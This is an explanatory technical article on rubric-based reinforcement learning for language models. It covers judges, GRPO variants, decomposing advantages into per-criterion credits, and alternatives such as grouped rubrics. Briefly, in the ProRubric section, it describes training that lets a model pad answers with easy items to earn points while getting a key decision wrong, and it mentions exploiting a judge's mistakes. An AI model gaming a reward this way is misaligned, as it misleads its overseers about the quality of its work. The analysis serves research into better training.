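# Token-level credit assignment in rubric-based reinforcement learning for language models

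## Rubrics, judges and group-relative policy optimisation

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as medical advice or scientific explanation. A second model, the judge, marks each response against a written list of requirements, the rubric, and training makes well-marked responses more likely. The usual procedure adds the marks into one number and applies it to the whole response, so it treats a sentence that earned marks the same as one that lost them. Token-level credit assignment means working out which parts of the text earned or lost marks and training the model accordingly. Researchers have proposed several methods for doing this with rubrics since 2025.

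### Open-ended tasks

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches the length limit. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so the model being trained is the policy and each token is an action. Because the draw is random, the same prompt yields different responses on different runs, and training works by comparing those responses.

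The comparison needs a score. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer against the known one, and in coding it can run tests. Medical consultation has no such check because many different responses are valid and their quality has several dimensions, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoCA*. One older workaround is to train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. They propose rubrics as a middle ground between an exact check and a general preference.

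### What a rubric contains

The term "rubric" comes from educational assessment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently of one another. Most rubric-based training uses atomic rubrics, the finest-grained kind in the survey's classification, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

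The rubric below, slightly shortened, comes from Gunjal and colleagues' RaR-Medicine dataset. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. The right-hand column shows the verdicts on an invented reply that correctly calculates 780 mEq, recommends giving all of it and includes no warning.

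| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 0 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before giving the reduced dose | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | 1 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | 0 |
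| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 1 |

The last line is a negative criterion. It describes a mistake, so a verdict of 1 means the response made the mistake and loses a point.

This convention is easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues print a chemistry rubric that also gives one criterion a weight of −1, but words it as something the answer must *not* do. If the criterion is taken literally, an answer that avoids the error meets it and loses a point. In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues remove the problem by wording such criteria positively and giving them a positive weight of 0.9. Zhu and colleagues, who train on the same data, keep the original wording and the signed weights, so any criterion worded like the chemistry one would penalise an answer for avoiding the error.

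### Judges and verdicts

A verdict is the judge's mark for one response on one criterion, normally 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The simplest judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade. Zhu and colleagues give the model gpt-oss-120b the question, the response and the numbered criteria in a single call, and it returns "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT" for each criterion. Under their instructions, a criterion with several parts is met only if every part holds, but a response doesn't have to cover every example that follows "such as".

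Other developers train a judge for the task. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that an off-the-shelf judge did not give the best results in training, so they fine-tuned one on human verdicts. To test finished models, they prompt OpenAI's o3-mini because that is simple and easy to reproduce. Any judge's errors pass directly into the reward, but some criteria don't need a judge. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses fixed rules to check length limits and format requirements, and prompts DeepSeek-V3 to assess criteria such as style and tone.

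### Three ways to combine verdicts

Write $z_{ij}$ for the verdict on response $i$ and criterion $j$, and $s_j$ for the weight of that criterion. The most common rule for open-ended questions is the weighted sum, which Zhu and colleagues use, as do Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j s_j z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} s_j}$$

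The scalar reward is $R_i$. Because the denominator includes only the positive weights, a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores exactly 1. The bicarbonate reply scores 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points out of a possible 22, a reward of about 0.32. Gunjal and colleagues include all the weights in the denominator, which gives the same reward when every weight is positive, as in their experiments.

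Research on instruction following, where a prompt carries a list of constraints such as "use three paragraphs" or "avoid technical terms", mostly uses one of two unweighted rules. With $M$ criteria, the share of criteria met is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij}$$

and the all-or-nothing rule multiplies the verdicts, so that a single failure brings the reward to zero:

$$R_i = \prod_{j=1}^{M} z_{ij}$$

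Both rules assume that every criterion describes something desirable. If the last line of the bicarbonate rubric became "warns of the risk of overcorrection", the reply would meet two of the seven criteria, so it would score 0.29 under the share rule and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule.

*Rubrics to Tokens* argues that all-or-nothing rewards are sparse, because a weak model rarely meets every constraint at once and learns nothing from a prompt when none of its responses succeeds. It also argues that rewarding the share of criteria met is ambiguous, because two responses can get the same score by meeting entirely different constraints.

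### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, for training on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate at each token how well the response is likely to turn out. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares responses with one another. For each prompt:

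1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, Gunjal and colleagues 16, Zhu and colleagues 8.
2. Each response receives a scalar reward $R_i$, here from the judge's verdicts and one of the rules above.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward, giving the advantage $A_i = R_i - \bar R$. A positive advantage marks a response that did better than its siblings, and a negative one a response that did worse.
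4. In the original version the program also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that $A_i = (R_i - \bar R)/\mathrm{std}(R)$.
5. Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$, and the program adjusts the policy to increase

$$\frac1G\sum_i\Big(\frac1{T_i}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}\Big),\qquad \ell_{i,t}=\min\big\{A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big\}$$

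The sums run over the responses in the group and the tokens of each response. $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the policy's current probability for token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. Increasing the objective means making each token of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a token with a positive advantage has no further effect once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, and the same applies to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which Zhu and colleagues leave out.

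### Why some versions drop the division

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a common scale, but it also changes how much each prompt counts. When nearly all responses to a prompt succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that omits the division.

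If four of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles every advantage, from ±0.5 to ±1. If seven succeed, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples the advantages, and the lone failure goes from −0.88 to −2.65. That failure's advantage is larger in magnitude than any in the even group, but the average magnitude is smaller, at 0.66 against 1. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the effect when it describes advantages as systematically larger in groups where nearly all responses get the same reward than in evenly split ones.

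*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact form of the effect for large groups with success-or-failure rewards. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, Dr. GRPO in effect maximises the average of $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO therefore gives a small improvement in $p$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, so the division changes how much weight each prompt gets during training but not the optimum.

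Rubric rewards make this problem worse because they take many values between 0 and 1. Suppose that four responses to the bicarbonate question score 10 points out of 22 and the other four score 11. After the division, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had scored nothing and four had scored full marks. A one-point difference, which might come from a single mistaken verdict on a minor criterion, then moves the policy as much as a 22-point difference would. Zhu and colleagues omit the division so that such low-variance groups do not count too heavily. Rezaei and colleagues keep it, as does *Rubrics to Tokens*, so the "GRPO" baselines in this literature are not all the same algorithm.

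Dr. GRPO also removes the factor $1/T_i$. This factor gives a long bad response a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the policy to make wrong responses longer. Zhu and colleagues keep the factor, so they adopt only half of the correction.

### The credit assignment problem

Uniform broadcast gives every token of a response the same advantage. In the bicarbonate reply, the tokens that apply the formula correctly become more or less likely together with the tokens that recommend a dangerous dose. Credit assignment is the problem of replacing the shared $A_i$ with a separate advantage for each token that reflects its contribution to the reward.

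Credit is hard to assign to individual tokens because a verdict covers the whole response and doesn't show which part met or broke the criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* starts from the hypothesis that for many criteria only a few tokens matter. For example, if a prompt forbids mathematical formulas, the penalty should fall only on the formula. Other criteria, such as a limit on total length, don't correspond to any obvious part of the response.

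Attempts to assign credit within a response are older than rubric-based training. In 2023 and 2024, work on human feedback tried to attach judgements to short stretches of text, called spans, and *Rubrics to Tokens* cites several methods from those years in which a separate model marked the spans. In mathematics, researchers built step-level reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as its final answer. An influential example is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues (2023). *DeepSeekMath* included a step-level version of GRPO, which normalised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Step labels are expensive, as Gunjal and colleagues note, and they require a response that divides into steps. Rubric-based work has the same aim, but now uses the rubric's criteria to guide what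 to look for in the text.

### Test sets

Seven datasets recur in the experiments. Three consist of questions with weighted rubrics:

- RaR-Medicine has about 20,000 medical questions, half of them on diagnosis, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Zhu and colleagues set aside 2,242 questions for testing.
- RaR-Science is its counterpart for physics, chemistry and biology, of about the same size, with rubrics by o3-mini. Zhu and colleagues test on 2,292 of its questions.
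- HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria.

The other four test instruction following:

- IFEval has 541 machine-written prompts whose constraints a program can check.
- IFBench has 300 prompts written by people, also with constraints that a program can check.
- MulDimIF covers a wide range of constraint types. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses it both as a test and as one source of its training data, and so counts it as an in-domain test.
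- AdvancedIF has 1,645 dialogues with prompts and rubrics by human experts. It covers single prompts with six or more instructions, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and instructions in the system prompt, the standing directions that a developer gives a model.

Papers report AdvancedIF scores differently. He and colleagues count a response as correct only if it meets every criterion. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses only the single-prompt category and reports both this all-or-nothing score and the share of individual criteria met. That share pools criteria across all responses, so a response that meets nine of ten criteria adds nine successes to it but counts as a failure under the all-or-nothing rule.

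## The standard method: one score for the whole response

Later methods use Gunjal and colleagues' Rubrics as Rewards (RaR) as their baseline. RaR combines a scalar reward with GRPO and uniform broadcast. It does improve models, so the case for finer credit assignment depends on how much information the scalar reward discards and whether ordinary training makes up for it.

### How well Rubrics as Rewards works

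Gunjal and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and trained it for 300 steps on medical or scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rubrics label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The experiment compared five rewards:

| Reward | What the judge receives besides question and response | What the judge returns |
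|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference-Likert | A reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| RaR-Predefined | Four generic criteria, the same for all questions | A verdict on each, with equal weights |
| RaR-Explicit | The question's own rubric | A verdict on each criterion, for a weighted sum |
| RaR-Implicit | The question's own rubric | One rating from 1 to 10 |

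RaR-Implicit did best. Compared with Direct-Likert, it raised the HealthBench score by up to 31 per cent and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 per cent. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini marked both the training and test responses. The GPQA questions have known answers, so measuring accuracy doesn't require a judge's opinion. For an earlier version of the work, Gunjal and colleagues reported absolute scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations of 0.249 for the judge without a rubric and 0.319 for RaR-Implicit. RaR-Predefined did worse than the question-specific rubrics because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires.

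Part of the gain comes from the reference answers behind the rubrics. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 23.9 per cent when the judge used in training had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7 when it had a reference answer, 32.0 when it had a rubric written without one, and 35.9 when it had a rubric written from one. Each source alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8, no better than synthetic rubrics written from reference answers. The paper describes even its weakest rubric variant as significantly better than giving the judge only a reference answer (Reference-Likert), but the difference is only 0.3 points and the paper gives no error estimate.

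Rubrics also helped when a weaker model was the judge, though unevenly. Switching from Direct-Likert to RaR-Implicit improved the trained policy by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with the 14-billion version, 0.8 with the 32-billion version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

### A weighted sum or one overall rating

RaR-Explicit adds up the verdicts with a formula, while RaR-Implicit has the judge weigh the criteria and give an overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues found that RaR-Implicit performed better. They describe fixed weighted sums as "brittle" and difficult to tune but easier to interpret, and say the choice depends on the application.

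RaR-Explicit may have done worse because its weights were poor, or because the judge does better when it considers the whole rubric at once. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because RaR-Explicit used a single hand-picked set of weights (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones) and also had the judge assess each criterion separately. A test of rubric design suggests that exact weights matter less than coverage. Removing the importance labels changed the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9.

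An overall rating can also fail to distinguish responses. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately to answer questions and to write rubrics, and used a judge that gave a single score under each rubric. They checked the same 100 prompts at five points in training. All the responses to a prompt received the same reward for 27 to 32 per cent of prompts at the first four points, and for 44 per cent at the last. The policy learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards. The rewards may be identical because the rubric is vague or because the responses really are alike, and the model's own rubrics may be worse than those in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

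The weighted sum is useful for credit assignment because it records how the response did on each criterion. If a judge only rates the whole response 7 out of 10, we can't tell which criteria lowered the score. Zhu and colleagues therefore build on the weighted sum. Their "RaR" baseline is this explicit variant, which was the weaker of the two in the original comparison.

Even so, the baseline performs well. When Zhu and colleagues used it to train the newer Qwen3-8B for 400 steps, the average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 60.3 per cent, and the score on held-out RaR-Medicine questions rose from 54.2 to 65.0. The standard deviation of the average across three random seeds was 0.24 points, so variation between runs does not explain the five-point gain.

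### An example with four responses

Take a rubric with three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a group of four responses:

| Response | Criterion 1 (weight 5) | Criterion 2 (weight 3) | Criterion 3 (weight 2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| $y_4$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The mean reward is 0.5, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ have zero advantage and no effect on the policy, although each did something well that the other did badly. GRPO makes every token of $y_3$ more likely, including any passage that caused it to fail criterion 3, and every token of $y_4$ less likely, including the passage that met that criterion. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of the advantages but not their signs.

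### Splitting the advantage by criterion

The weighted sum makes it possible to trace each advantage back to the criteria. Write $S$ for the sum of the positive weights and $\bar z_j$ for the share of responses in the group with a verdict of 1 on criterion $j$. The mean reward of the group is

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j\bar z_j$$

Subtracting this from $R_i$, term by term, gives

$$A_i=R_i-\bar R=\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{s_j\,(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)}{S}$$

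$A_{ij}$ is the criterion credit: the part of the response's advantage that comes from criterion $j$. It is positive when the response did better on that criterion than the group average. For a negative criterion, $s_j$ is below zero, so a response that avoids the mistake earns positive credit if some of its siblings made it. In the example, half of the responses meet each criterion, and the credits are:

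| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| $y_2$ | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0 |
| $y_3$ | +0.25 | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| $y_4$ | −0.25 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.30 |

The decomposition is exact, but it requires a reward that adds up the verdicts. This includes the share of criteria met, which weights all criteria equally. The decomposition doesn't work for the all-or-nothing rule, because the value of meeting one criterion then depends on whether all the others are met.

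### What uniform broadcast removes

Zhu and colleagues use these credits to state precisely what the standard method loses. Their Proposition 1 starts from an imaginary ideal allocation, a table $C^*$ for one response with a row for each criterion and a column for each token. The entry $C^*_{jt}$ is the credit that token $t$ deserves for criterion $j$. The only requirement is that each row average out to the criterion credit:

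$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}C^*_{jt}=A_{ij}$$

The ideal advantage for a token is the sum of its column. Uniform broadcast amounts to replacing every entry in a row with the row's average and then adding up the columns, so every column comes to $A_i$. The squared error, averaged over the tokens, is

$$\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\big(C^*_{jt}-A_{ij}\big)^2=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}_t\big(C^*_{jt}\big)$$

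Averaging removes exactly the variation within each row. Adding up each column then reduces its $M$ criterion credits to one number, so credits that sum to zero disappear, however large they are individually. The map from credits to token advantages has rank one, so its kernel (the set of inputs it maps to zero) has $M-1$ dimensions. A token whose ideal advantage has the opposite sign to $A_i$ is pushed in the wrong direction.

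For example, suppose that $y_3$ is ten tokens long. Five tokens determine the verdict on criterion 1, three others the verdict on criterion 2, and the last two the verdict on criterion 3. If we assign each criterion's credit only to the tokens that determine its verdict, and keep the row averages the same, the first eight tokens get +0.5 each and the last two get −0.5 each. The mean is still +0.3. Uniform broadcast gives all ten tokens +0.3, which raises the probability of the last two when it should fall. If $y_1$ has the same layout, its ideal advantages are +0.5 for five tokens and −0.5 for the other five, but uniform broadcast gives all ten tokens zero.

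Using one score for the whole response loses information in two ways. First, the credits for the criteria are added together, and the total doesn't show which criteria the response met. This would happen even if every response were a single token long. Second, every token gets the same score, so even with only one criterion, a response's opening pleasantries would earn as much credit as the passage that met the criterion.

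Fixing only one of the losses helps little. Applying token weights to the overall advantage recovers nothing from $y_1$, because its advantage is zero and stays zero under any weighting. Keeping the criteria separate but spreading each criterion's credit evenly over the tokens also changes nothing, because the credits still add up to $A_i$ at every token. A method has to both keep the criteria separate and weight the tokens, as Zhu and colleagues' CoCA does, or change how the verdicts are combined.

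Proposition 1 doesn't show that a meaningful ideal allocation exists, though, because it holds for any table with the right row averages. Such an allocation may not exist if, for example, $y_1$ fails criterion 2 because it leaves out a warning, since no token contains the omission.

### How many verdict profiles share a score

With $M$ yes-or-no criteria, there are $2^M$ possible verdict profiles but, if all the weights are equal, only $M+1$ possible rewards. Seven criteria, close to the average in the RaR datasets, give 128 profiles and 8 reward levels. Thirty-five of those profiles meet exactly three criteria, so they all receive the same reward.

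Unequal weights separate more profiles. The bicarbonate rubric also has seven criteria, but its weights allow every whole number of points from −1 to 22, giving 24 levels. The number of possible profiles overstates what a single update loses, because a group of eight responses contains at most eight profiles. A more informative measure is how often opposing credits occur in real groups.

### How often this happens in training

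Zhu and colleagues found that 54.6 per cent of responses in medicine and 50.4 per cent in science had an overall advantage with the opposite sign to at least one of their criterion credits. In the four-response example, this is true of $y_3$ and $y_4$. Responses whose credits cancel exactly, such as $y_1$ and $y_2$, are not counted, because an advantage of zero has no sign. The measure also doesn't account for the size of a credit, so a tiny credit from a minor criterion counts as much as a large one from an essential criterion.

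Many criteria contribute no credit. *RuACT* (2026) reports 122,768 observations from training Qwen3-4B on RaR-Medicine with GRPO, each consisting of the judge's verdicts on one criterion in one group. Every response failed the criterion in 25.19 per cent of them and met it in 35.69 per cent, so 60.88 per cent of the observations were of inactive criteria. Three groups in four contained both kinds. An inactive criterion has $z_{ij}=\bar z_j$ for every response, so $A_{ij}$ is zero whatever the criterion's weight and whichever tokens are chosen.

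The weight of an inactive criterion still counts in the denominator $S$, which makes all the advantages in the group smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this effect almost completely, but some versions, such as Zhu and colleagues', omit the division.

Larger groups would help only a little with the criteria that every response fails. *RuACT* describes a test in which the untrained model wrote eight responses, then wrote more for the criteria that all eight had failed. At least one new response met the criterion in 17 per cent of cases after 32 further attempts, and in 21 per cent after 64.

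Together, the two sets of measurements suggest that conflicts are normal and not necessarily a sign of badly designed rubrics. With about 7.5 criteria per question and 61 per cent of them inactive, roughly three criteria per group carry credit, though this estimate combines experiments that used different policies and judges. If the credits of three criteria were positive or negative independently and with equal probability, three-quarters of responses would have credits of both signs. Zhu and colleagues found conflicts in half of responses, probably in part because responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others.

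Zhu and colleagues also compared the initial and trained models criterion by criterion. In medicine, the model trained with the standard method met 36.7 per cent of the criteria that the initial model had failed, but failed 10.8 per cent of those the initial model had met. In science, the figures were 26.5 and 9.5 per cent. Misplaced credit could cause these new failures, but so could random variation between responses or a trade-off that sacrifices a minor criterion to meet a major one.

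### Does misplaced credit average out?

A wrong push in one response isn't necessarily a wrong push on average. The gradient of the expected reward, meaning the direction of change in the policy that increases the reward fastest, is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ is the direction of change that makes token $t$ more likely. The formula, a standard result in reinforcement learning, multiplies every token's gradient by the reward of the whole response, as uniform broadcast does.

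Irrelevant tokens do no harm on average because their pushes cancel. Suppose that the choice of token at some position has no influence, direct or indirect, on the verdict for criterion $j$. Given the text so far, the verdict is then independent of the choice, so the average push from that criterion is the expected verdict multiplied by

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=0$$

The sum runs over all possible tokens $a$, and it is zero because their probabilities always add up to 1. Each sample still pushes the token's probability up or down, so uniform broadcast adds variance (random noise) to the gradient estimate, but no bias (systematic error).

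Subtracting the group mean doesn't alter this conclusion. If $b_i$ is the average reward of the *other* responses in the group, then

$$A_i=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Since $b_i$ doesn't depend on response $i$, subtracting it introduces no bias. With eight responses, the expected update is seven-eighths of the true gradient, so it points in the same direction. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) subtracts $b_i$ directly, which removes the factor of seven-eighths. Clipping, division by the standard deviation and division by the response length introduce some bias, because each depends on the sampled responses. Zhu and colleagues' baseline uses clipping and division by length, so it is only approximately unbiased.

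The four responses illustrate this noise. The two that fail criterion 3 have an average advantage of +0.15 and the two that meet it have −0.15, so training on this group pushes the policy towards failing criterion 3. This is because both responses that meet criterion 3 happen to fail criterion 1, which has more weight. If the verdicts were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, then over many groups of four the responses that met criterion 3 would average +0.075 and the others −0.075, and the policy would learn the criterion correctly. If the two criteria really do conflict, so that content satisfying one breaks the other, then the policy is right to favour criterion 1, given its larger weight.

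Whether the noise averages out in time is an empirical question. Zhu and colleagues train for 400 steps with 64 questions each, a total of 25,600, drawn from a medical training set of 17,926. The policy is therefore trained on each question once or twice, with eight responses each time. Most of the averaging has to happen across questions, which depends on the policy generalising from one to another.

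One of their control experiments shows how harmful noise can be. CoCA gives the tokens of a response unequal weights, and Zhu and colleagues moved these weights to random positions in the response. Every token receives $A_i$ when averaged over all possible rearrangements, so the control is in effect uniform broadcast with extra noise. The average benchmark score was 53.1 per cent, compared with 60.3 for uniform broadcast and 55.3 for the untrained model. The experiment shows that an update can be right on average and still leave the model worse than it was before training. It doesn't measure the noise in uniform broadcast itself, which may be much smaller.

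Unequal token weights can also introduce bias. Suppose a response has begun well, so its expected advantage is +0.3, and the next word is equally likely to be "also" or "moreover", a choice that affects no criterion. Under uniform broadcast, the pushes towards the two words cancel on average. If a weighting scheme gives "moreover" a weight of 2 and "also" a weight of 1, the push towards "moreover" is twice as strong, and the word becomes more common even though it doesn't increase the reward.

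A weight that depends only on the preceding text avoids this error because it is the same for both words. Scaling the weights to average 1 over the whole response reintroduces the error, because each weight then depends on the token at its own position and on later tokens. A finer method may still work better if it removes more noise than it adds bias, but we can't determine whether it does from theory alone.

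### The case for keeping the scalar

Bhattarai and colleagues defend the scalar reward on other grounds. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from a set of about 100,000, all derived from scientific and technical documents. The judge is given the source passage and can award part of a criterion's weight, while the policy is given only the question. The optimiser receives the normalised sum of the marks and applies the same advantage to every token in the response.

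Their main argument is that the rubric has done its work before the sum is taken. A check that only accepts or rejects a response gives two reward levels, whereas a rubric also distinguishes a partly correct response from a worthless one, which matters early in training when few responses are fully correct. The difference in reward between responses $a$ and $b$ is

$$R_a-R_b=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{S}\,(z_{aj}-z_{bj})$$

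so failing a criterion always lowers the reward by a definite amount. Bhattarai and colleagues call this "localization" and place it in the measurement instead of the optimiser. The equation expresses the same additivity as the decomposition into criterion credits. For $y_1$ and $y_2$ its terms are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to zero. It guarantees that a failure has a price, but the optimiser still cannot tell which failure it was or which tokens caused it.

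Their argument about noise is stronger. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the error in the reward has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j s_j\big)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

when all weights are positive. The effective number of criteria, $M_{\text{eff}}$, equals $M$ for equal weights and is smaller for unequal ones. The six positive criteria of the bicarbonate rubric count as 5.5, and the three in the four-response example as about 2.6. As Bhattarai and colleagues point out, errors that the criteria share, such as a general preference for confident prose, don't average out.

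They conclude that scoring each criterion separately is better than making a single overall judgement when the errors are at least partly independent. They don't test this, and Gunjal and colleagues found that the overall rating did better when the judge was given the rubric.

In Bhattarai and colleagues' study, the standard method raised the score on held-out rubrics from 26.1 to 71.7 per cent, compared with 41.8 for supervised training on answers from the same documents. However, the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. Gains on outside benchmarks were smaller, at about 1 point on GSM8K and 3 on MATH, both mathematics tests, and 8 to 9 points on two versions of GPQA. The base model scored about 25 per cent on GPQA, the same as guessing among four options. These results come from a single training run, and no comparison isolates the contribution of the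 rubric.

Averaging errors is still a real benefit of the scalar reward. Suppose $y_3$ met criterion 3 but the judge overlooked it. The advantage would be +0.30 instead of the correct +0.45, so uniform broadcast would still push every token in the right direction. Under the ideal ten-token allocation, the two tokens responsible for criterion 3 would each receive −0.5 instead of the correct +0.25, and the policy would learn to avoid a correct passage.

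## Other ways of combining the criterion scores

Uniform broadcast needs one number per response, which can be computed in ways other than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO and its shared advantage and change only how this number is computed. Their results help to show how much of the standard method's weakness comes from summing the verdicts and how much comes from giving every token the same advantage.

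### Criteria that must hold together

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this misleads training when one decision matters more than the rest. A model that can't reliably tell whether a patient needs emergency care can win back the lost points with easy additions, such as a reminder to drink water. This can happen even if the judge scores every criterion correctly, so it differs from exploiting a judge's mistakes.

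The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In clinical triage, these are ruling out dangerous causes, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. A response earns a group's weight only if it complies with every criterion in the group. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ complies with criterion $j$, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the mistake. With groups $I_1,\dots,I_K$, the reward is

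$$R_i=\frac{\sum_{k}W_k\prod_{j\in I_k}q_{ij}}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{j\in I_k}|s_j|$$

With a single group, this is the all-or-nothing rule.

The bicarbonate reply calculates 780 mEq correctly but recommends giving all of it. If one group contains the two calculation criteria (8 points) and the other contains the five criteria about the dose and its risks (15 points), the reply's reward is 8/23, or 0.35, close to the 0.32 from the weighted sum. If the reply adds a remark that the acidosis is severe, the weighted sum rises to 0.41 but the grouped reward doesn't change, because the recommended dose is still wrong.

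The value of meeting a criterion now depends on the rest of its group. If a response meets each of the other four dosing criteria independently with probability 0.5, the remark about severity is worth 0.04 on average. If that probability is 0.9, the remark is worth 0.43 on average. Under the weighted sum, it is always worth 0.09.

ProRubric also ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group regardless of the rest of the response. A language model writes the descriptions once, before training, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

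### Changing only the combination rule

To test this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score that rubric-based training raises. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria on which physicians had agreed, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and a different model supplied the training rewards. The trained results are averages over three seeds:

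| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
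| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

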